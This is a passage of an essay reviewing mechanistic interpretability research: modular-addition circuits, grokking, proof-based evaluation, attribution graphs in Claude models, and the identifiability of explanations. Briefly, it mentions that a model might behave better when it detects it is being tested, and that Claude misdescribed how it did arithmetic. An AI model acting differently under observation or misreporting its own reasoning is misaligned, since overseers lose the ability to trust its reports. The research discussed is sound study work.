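In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, an algorithm that gives the right sums is only behaviourally faithful until someone shows that the network's intermediate steps match it. Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights that convert each input into activations. Only six of the 56 possible distinct frequencies had appreciable strength there, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The weights from the units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. The cosines and sines of a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in what those weights pick up from the units.

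The researchers then removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would produce a loss of 4.73, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the researchers deleted only what the ten waves pick up from the units, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. The 70% reduction was small in absolute terms because there was so little loss to remove, but it shows that the network can do without the parts that the algorithm leaves out.

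The fit is less exact for individual units. A formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units, but less in the other 79. Replacing those 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

The account also didn't explain how the network multiplies. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but an ordinary unit can only add up its inputs and turn negative sums into zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of units, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. The paper explains this step for a related network, which adds modulo 59 and has fixed attention. Each unit there takes a wave with its own shift along the circle and cuts off the negative half. Its output weights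 form another wave, with twice the shift. The product of the two is the height of a thin rectangle, and with hundreds of units the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. By calculus, this area is proportional to the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is the score the algorithm needs. In the network the paper examines most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. In 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, still thought that earlier work had not fully explained how the units' contributions combine into one answer. In the two-layer networks they studied, each unit gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels because the units' phase shifts are spread evenly around the circle. The meaning of "fully" seems to have depended on which parts the researchers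 were willing to treat as basic.

Knowing the algorithm for addition has helped researchers understand a second task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for the waves used in addition, found a mixture of all frequencies, and concluded that multiplication uses a different and less interpretable algorithm. But if we write each nonzero number as a power of the same base, we can multiply numbers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are arranged around the circle by their exponents, the mixture reduces to a few frequencies. The network uses the same kind of mechanism as it does for addition, but researchers could recognise it only after describing the inputs by their exponents.

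### The late jump from memorising to generalising

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks trained on such tasks often get every training example right long before they can handle new ones. This delayed jump in test performance is called grokking. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had memorised the training examples after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through them. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose quickly to nearly 100%, so from the outside the network appeared to learn the task suddenly.

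The researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them throughout the training run. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has only memorised the examples, because memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

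During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, while restricted loss stayed high. From then until epoch 9,400, the algorithm developed while training and test loss hardly moved. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and test loss dropped. The jump in test performance therefore came at the end of a gradual process, when the network lost what it had memorised and the remaining algorithm could determine the answers.

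Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, may explain why the network discards memorised answers even though they are all correct. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising takes more or larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the algorithm's needs stay the same. Once both solutions fit the training examples, weight decay favours the one that needs fewer or smaller weights.

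Some of their other experiments fit this account well. Networks trained on 60% or more of the sums generalised at once, while those trained on only 10% or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With the smaller modulus of 53, where there is less to memorise, networks needed stronger weight decay to generalise. Grokking didn't occur without weight decay or some substitute.

That last result does not hold for grokking in general. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reviews rival explanations, including one from Kumar and colleagues, who produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. They attribute the delay to how slowly a network changes its initial features. Leon suggests that many of the rival accounts may describe the same process at different levels, but concludes that nobody has yet unified them.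 The modular-addition work explains one network's jump in detail but does not explain every such jump.

Even for this task, the account doesn't predict when the jump will come. Networks trained with different seeds all finished memorising at about the same time, but they learned the algorithm and lost the memorised answers at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general threshold for predicting the transition.

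### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

The tests described so far produce percentages, with no obvious way to combine them into a measure of how much of a network a mechanism explains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring an explanation by how well it helps us prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. If we know how the network works, we should be able to prove a bound nearly as high with far less computation.

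Another small network studied this way picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, instead of doing modular addition. It is a transformer with a single attention head and no layer of ordinary units. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. Given 10, 12, 11 and 3, it places roughly 73% of its attention on the 12, so the network answers 12.

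There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and proves an accuracy of 99.92%, averaged over 151 networks trained with different seeds. Because of how the head blends information, a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more varied inputs that mix them. A shorter proof therefore checks only the simpler inputs. It takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

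The next proofs use the whole mechanism, including the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. They need about 2 million operations, but the best one Gross and colleagues report guarantees only 70% accuracy. The networks are just as accurate as before, but the guarantee drops because a proof has to assume that any part it doesn't examine takes the values most likely to cause mistakes. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, so the guarantee does seem to reflect how faithful the description is.

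This kind of proof is a valid deduction, as Hempel wanted, but a description of the mechanism makes it short. It also needs no theory of learning, because it takes the finished weights as given and holds however they were produced.

A serious weakness of the method is that small errors add up. Suppose a description leaves out a hundred effects, each of which shifts a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total is usually around 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out all of them pointing the same way has to allow for 1.0. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's weight tables separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a correct explanation may still give a poor guarantee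 when the network also contains a lot of unstructured noise.

Yip and colleagues had the same trouble with their rectangles. The quick proof for their main network guaranteed only that the approximation error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when the true error was 3% to 5%. A failed proof can still be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks trained on other mathematical operations. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out not to fit the proposed explanation.

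*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to score an explanation's accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and its simplicity by how short the proof is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) instead measures simplicity by the length of the description, and notes that there is no universal measure because how complex an explanation seems depends partly on who is reading it. Proof length doesn't depend on the reader, but it favors whatever shortens a calculation, which may not be what helps a person understand.

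People have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an alternative. A second network, called a crosscoder, is trained to describe the activations of many layers using a shared set of features, and a general recipe then turns those features into a proof. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of ordinary units but not for the whole model. One cause is that several features often act on the same unit, so their effects can't simply be added up. So far, whole-network guarantees of this kind exist only for toy tasks.

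### Why these frequencies, and why this algorithm?

The mechanism doesn't explain why the network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. No single frequency is better than any other. If we relabel every number by doubling it modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, but frequency 14 becomes frequency 7. Other multipliers turn it into any frequency we like. We can infer from the mechanism that a good set of frequencies must separate the right answer from every wrong one, which is why 1 to 5 would be a poor choice, but a great many sets meet that requirement.

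Different training runs do produce different sets of frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the run with four other seeds, one network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Across the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. The choice seems to depend on the random starting weights. He and colleagues prove for simplified two-layer networks that the frequency with the best start in each unit comes to dominate the others.

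The choice of algorithm is harder to explain. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves may be able to represent modular addition, but training won't necessarily discover them. Other methods would also give the right sums, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changes in the training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. Weight decay plausibly explains why a compact method displaced the memorised answers, but not why gradient descent arrived at this compact method instead of another.

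## How much of a large language model's behaviour do partial mechanisms explain?

Researchers could try to explain everything the network that adds modulo 113 does, because it has only one job. A language model does thousands of jobs with the same weights, and most explanations of one start from a single kind of sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, they traced most of the choice between "Mary" and "John" to 26 heads.

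### Twenty-six heads and one missing name

The circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect the repetition by attending from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads, which normally help a model continue repeated text, also detect it, but they rely on previous token heads, which record, at each word, which word came before it.

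At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") collect this information from the second "John" and pass it to three name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to into the output. This signal turns the name movers' attention away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary". It does this more by conveying the position of the first "John" than by conveying the name itself. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The last group, eight backup heads, takes over the copying if researchers ablate the name movers.

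The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They took one head's contribution to one later component, replaced it with the contribution from a sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how much the score for "Mary" fell relative to the score for "John". Once they had a candidate, they tested its supposed function separately. For example, when they passed a name straight through a name mover, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

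Wang and colleagues measured how much the circuit explains using the raw scores that GPT-2 small gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 above the wrong one, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences about three unrelated people, the gap fell to 3.10, or 87% of the original. They call this measure faithfulness. It is closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, because it compares results and can miss mechanisms that the model also uses.

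If a model ran two identical circuits side by side, either of which was enough for the task, someone who found only one would get a perfect score despite missing half the mechanism. A second measure, completeness, is meant to catch this. The researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and if the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when a search program picked heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, it found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

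The 87% figure also covers less of the model's behaviour than it seems to. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the ordinary layers, and when they removed all of those after the first, the model could not do the task. Averaging over similar sentences also preserves what the sentences have in common, including that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the same task at about 80%. The results may differ because a model can rank the right name above the wrong one and still give its highest probability to some other word, such as "the".

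Even so, the account led to a correct prediction about sentences it was not built on. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The team admits that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

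### How to draw a graph of one answer

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built their explanations from features instead of attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

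Researchers first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's ordinary layers. This network has 30 million features, but its training penalises using many at once, so on average only 235 are active at each word or piece of a word. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Substituting these features for the ordinary layers gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but not very accurate. On prompts selected to be neither too hard nor too easy for a smaller model, the best replacement for that model chose the same next word only half the time.

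For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore patch the replacement model in two ways. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between it and the original model at each point, and they fix its attention patterns to the original's. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The patches guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

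The researchers can now draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and its links show how strongly each node affects later ones. With the attention patterns fixed, these effects simply add up. The total input to a feature t is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier node s and wₛₜ is the weight of the link from s to t. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 has a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 2 has a weight of 0.4. They contribute 1.5 and 0.8. If an error node contributes another 0.7, the total is 3.0, and nearly a quarter of it comes from something nobody can interpret.

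Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A pruning program keeps only the most influential nodes, typically a tenth of the total, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening on that model, for instance by suppressing a group of features and measuring how others change. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer will respond as the graph predicts. They put most weight on changes in the model's final output, which are not guaranteed to match the graph's predictions.

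### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could work out the state first and then the capital. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and together the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin".

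When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and substituted them for the "Texas" features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

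This is good evidence of invariance in Woodward's sense, because setting the intermediate step to a new value changes the answer in the way the mechanism implies. The invariance has limits, because the swapped-in places that were not American states needed a stronger intervention before the answer changed. The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. A diagram with only the two-step route would therefore be true but incomplete, since the model uses both routes at the same time.

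### Two routes to 95

The same model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "ends in 5". The model needs both routes to reach 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

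Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of each route. Weakening the approximate features for the two inputs also weakened the feature for the rough total but did not affect the last-digit route. Suppressing the feature for 6 plus 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still had the rough size but had lost the final digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match the graph.

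The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside explicit sums. One case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volumes are counted from a year ending in 9, so volume 36 appeared in a year ending in 5, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. This part of the mechanism is therefore stable across very different inputs. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

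### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a rough impression based on prompts the researchers chose themselves, so it does not measure the share of the model's behaviour that they can explain. They also counted learning something interesting as a success, which is a lower standard than the tests of faithfulness and completeness for the circuit in GPT-2 small.

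The graphs' largest omission is how the original model forms its attention patterns. The graphs copy these patterns, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the graph could not show an important step in which the "opposite" features affected the "large" features by changing what the attention heads attended to.

The indirect-object circuit has almost the opposite gap. It explains a good deal about attention but nothing about the ordinary layers. Most of the circuit explains why the name movers attend to "Mary", which an attribution graph of "John gave a drink to" would take as given. The two kinds of account are hard to combine because they use different parts (whole heads in one, features in the other) and researchers worked them out on different models.

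### Swapping one concept for another

An attribution graph covers one answer at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for representations that many different computations share. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model.

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand sample texts. This gives each word a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that word at some point. Because of the averaging, the direction for "spider" reflects a general tendency to mention spiders rather than the word's use in one particular text. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. About 25 directions are noticeably active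 at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

To intervene, the researchers measure how strongly the activations point in two of these directions, exchange the two values, and leave everything else as it was. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers. Some of the swaps changed the output and others did not:

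| What the model had to do | Swap | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many legs the web-spinning animal has | spider to ant | 8 becomes 6 |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish to French | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish to French | None: it continues in Spanish |
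| Say how many characters a line has | forties to sixties | 46 becomes 65 |
| Continue a text with line breaks | forties to sixties | None: the line breaks in the same place |

The model must represent the language of a Spanish passage to continue it, and it must keep some count of the characters to break lines at the right width. It does both without using the J-space, which seems to matter when the model has to report a fact or use it in a further step. Removing the ten strongest directions at every word gave further evidence for this. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider to nearly zero, but the model remained about as good at judging whether a text was positive or negative and at finding answers in a passage.

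On fifty two-step questions, the swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The animal does seem to be an intermediate step, because swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth in the network.

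In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested the same swap on several questions. After they replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent, although the prompts still said "France". Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. When these swaps work, they show that several mechanisms use the same representation, which a separate graph for each question could only suggest.

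Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now heads a team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). He reports that he replicated the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, and he is convinced that models store some intermediate results in such a space. He is less sure of the finer details, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models. The term "global workspace" comes from neuroscience, where it names a proposed system that makes selected information available throughout the brain. The results of the swaps do not depend on this comparison with the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscience theory, see close parallels but note that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains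 the workspace in a brain.

### Do the mechanisms add up?

A thousand graphs as good as the one for Dallas would not necessarily explain the model. Ameisen and colleagues tried to go beyond single prompts by calculating the connections between features directly from the weights of their replacement network. Most of what they found was interference. Because millions of features share the same activations, nearly every feature has some connection to every other, including many that are never active at the same time and so never affect one another. When they kept only the features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most of the remaining connections made sense, and the two routes to 95 proved to be a special case of a general pattern. Combining mechanisms across prompts therefore worked within one narrow task but was much harder across the whole model.

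A language model may not follow any single procedure. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argued in 2025 that language models hold many different kinds of mechanisms, which work side by side. The cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku support this, since the model used several routes to the answer on nearly every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues examined. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through the word "sport", which makes the names of sports in general more likely. Someone who found only one of these routes would have a true explanation but would still be wrong about what happens when that route fails.

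Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a similar pattern in neural networks of all kinds. On his account, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the thing it represents and supports good predictions. Predictions that come from luck or memorised examples don't count. He argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured. Their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the subject, and their competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable within a limited area. A good scientific theory would derive the same results from a few principles. He thinks this fracturing would explain why a network can do a very difficult task and then fail at an easy one.

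Freeborn deliberately leaves language models for later, because discussing them would first require settling whether they understand language and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. Still, his description fits the arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku rather well. The small network that adds modulo 113 uses one method for every sum, while Haiku combines a rough estimate with a memorised table of last digits. If most of Haiku's abilities are like this, a long list of partial mechanisms may be the most accurate explanation available. That list would fare poorly by Kitcher's standard of unification because the model itself is not unified.

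The method may also split a single mechanism into parts. Lindsey and colleagues warn that two of their features may belong to one mechanism, so they probably underestimate how general the mechanisms are. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The graphs alone would therefore make the three computations look more different than they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that at least some of the fragmentation decreases as models improve. The J-space is further evidence of common structure, though much of the model's processing seems to happen outside it.

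### Full understanding or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole models. Lindsey and colleagues aim to reverse engineer language models so that people can understand them better and judge whether they are fit for their purpose. They compare their field to biology before its major theories, when careful description supplied the concepts that later explanations needed. On this view, a method that works on a quarter of prompts is useful even if it never becomes reliable, because its failures show what a better method would have to do.

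Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once had similar ambitions, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, it announced that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems that bear directly on making artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) turn out well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and have a measurable result. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading the reasoning it writes out, and turn to complicated ones only when those fail. The team still sees a place for work driven by curiosity if it has a time limit and ends with a test on a proxy task.

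*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the pivot with a case from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying whether a Claude Sonnet model represents the fact that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave better during a test than afterwards. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead" because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

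One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what theirs would change. That is true of Newton and Darwin, but it ignores the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues more specifically that if every method has to beat a simple baseline on some measure, researchers will keep the methods that improve the measure, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. Steering, for example, can change a model's behaviour in every test without showing which mechanism it acts on, in which case nobody can say under what conditions it will fail.

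The two groups agree about what the present methods can do. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method to search a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed it. The two groups disagree about whether further work will overcome this limitation soon enough to matter.

The Jacobian lens came out of research into how models work, but it also needs few resources, and Nanda says in his commentary that it works well with as few as ten short prompts. He wants to use it to audit Google's Gemini models. When a model behaves oddly, he expects the lens to help auditors find explanations they would not have thought of, but also to produce many false alarms. He would not be surprised if it were no help in a particular investigation.

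## Can two different mechanisms fit the same network equally well?

With a theory of learning, researchers might be able to rule out a mechanism in advance for a certain kind of network. Without one, they have to choose between proposed mechanisms using evidence from the network itself, and that evidence may not favour any of them.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out the values of its parameters. Suppose a shop adds a delivery fee and a packing fee to every order, but its receipts show only their sum. No number of receipts will reveal the separate fees, so they are not identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in a similar sense, that is, whether exactly one explanation of a given behaviour passes the usual tests.

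### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, x and y, two layers of three units and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking for x without y and for y without x. Explaining the network requires identifying which method it uses and which units carry out the intermediate steps.

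Some researchers first find the parts of a network involved in a task and then work out what they do, as Wang and colleagues did with the attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that might be carrying it out.

To test the circuit-first approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that fit their activations. The average circuit had about 536 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

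One unit can be interpreted in several ways. As a simple invented example, suppose unit P outputs 2x + y and unit Q outputs x + 2y.

| x | y | P | Q | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we count P as "on" whenever it is at least 1, it detects that at least one input is 1. If we count it as on only at 3, it detects that both are. The same is true of Q. We could therefore say that P checks for "at least one" and Q for "both", or the other way round, and the table is consistent with either interpretation. Interventions such as swapping values between runs could settle this. They would show that both interpretations are wrong if later layers use the sum of P and Q, outputting 1 when it is close to 3.

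The algorithm-first approach does use interventions. If researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, the two must produce the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them among the network's units. That is fewer than 45,543, but more troubling because these explanations passed the stricter test.

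Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm could be located rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The researchers couldn't enumerate the circuits of much larger networks, but in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

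It is hard to say how much this matters for a language model. A network with two binary inputs faces only four different cases, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few cases to fit. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more to do, but it also has far more parts, which could allow more explanations. Some of the competing circuits may be compatible, since a network can have two pathways that each suffice for the task. Two different algorithms assigned to the same units are harder to reconcile.

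### Two algorithms for shuffling five cards

Research teams have disagreed in this way about a network that combines permutations, or shuffles. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing both. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does a more general version of the circular arithmetic in modular addition. A turn of the circle can be written as a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix for both turns together. Shuffles can also be written as matrices, and the network mainly used four-by-four ones. On this account, it looks up a matrix for each shuffle, multiplies the two, and scores each of the 120 possible answers by comparing its matrix with the product. The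 right answer scores highest.

The evidence for the algorithm looked strong. Two sets of matrices accounted for almost all of the network's input weights: the four-by-four set and a simpler one that records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the four-by-four product from the activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, much worse than guessing, while removing the parts the algorithm doesn't use made no difference.

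Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every unit sorts shuffles into sets, called cosets, and gives every shuffle in a set the same number.

One unit, for example, tracks whether the fifth card ends up in front. The first shuffle moves that card to one of places 1 to 5, which adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 respectively to the unit's input. The second shuffle brings a card to the front from one of those places, which adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the unit stays at zero. If the first shuffle puts the fifth card in place 4 and the second brings forward the card in place 2, the unit receives 2 + 2 = 4. It then becomes active and counts against every answer that has the fifth card in front. The unit also stays at zero when the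 sum is negative, so the network needs other units for those cases. With units for all 25 combinations of card and place, the network can eliminate every wrong answer.

Both teams supported their explanations with ablations or other interventions, and both believed they had completely reverse-engineered the network. Stander and colleagues commented that it is very hard to be confident in one's conclusions, even in such a simple and well-understood setting.

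*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* largely reconciles the two accounts. The matrices rearrange a small set of points. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards, they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each card. A unit that measures where a shuffle sends one of these points fits the matrix account. It also gives the same number to every shuffle that sends the point to the same place, so it fits the coset account too. Both teams had therefore described individual units correctly.

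Neither earlier account explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the units multiply matrices, and the coset account allowed many choices of numbers, some of which would make the network fail. The new account has one unit, or a few that act as one, for every pair of points, so a complete set for five points takes 25 units. It also explains why networks learn a second set of four-by-four matrices for shuffles much less often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The second set needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 units.

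The researchers then tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 trained networks. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks but nothing for about half, and the researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks. The poor guarantee alone doesn't refute the coset account. It is more worrying that Stander and colleagues' interventions, when repeated on a network that the coset account could not possibly describe, gave results in the same direction as before, so passing those tests had been only weak evidence for the account.

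This case is more encouraging than that of the XOR networks, because two mechanisms that seemed incompatible turned out to be parts of a third. Researchers discovered this by asking for more detail than either team had given. But nobody would have looked for the third mechanism if only one team had studied the problem.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

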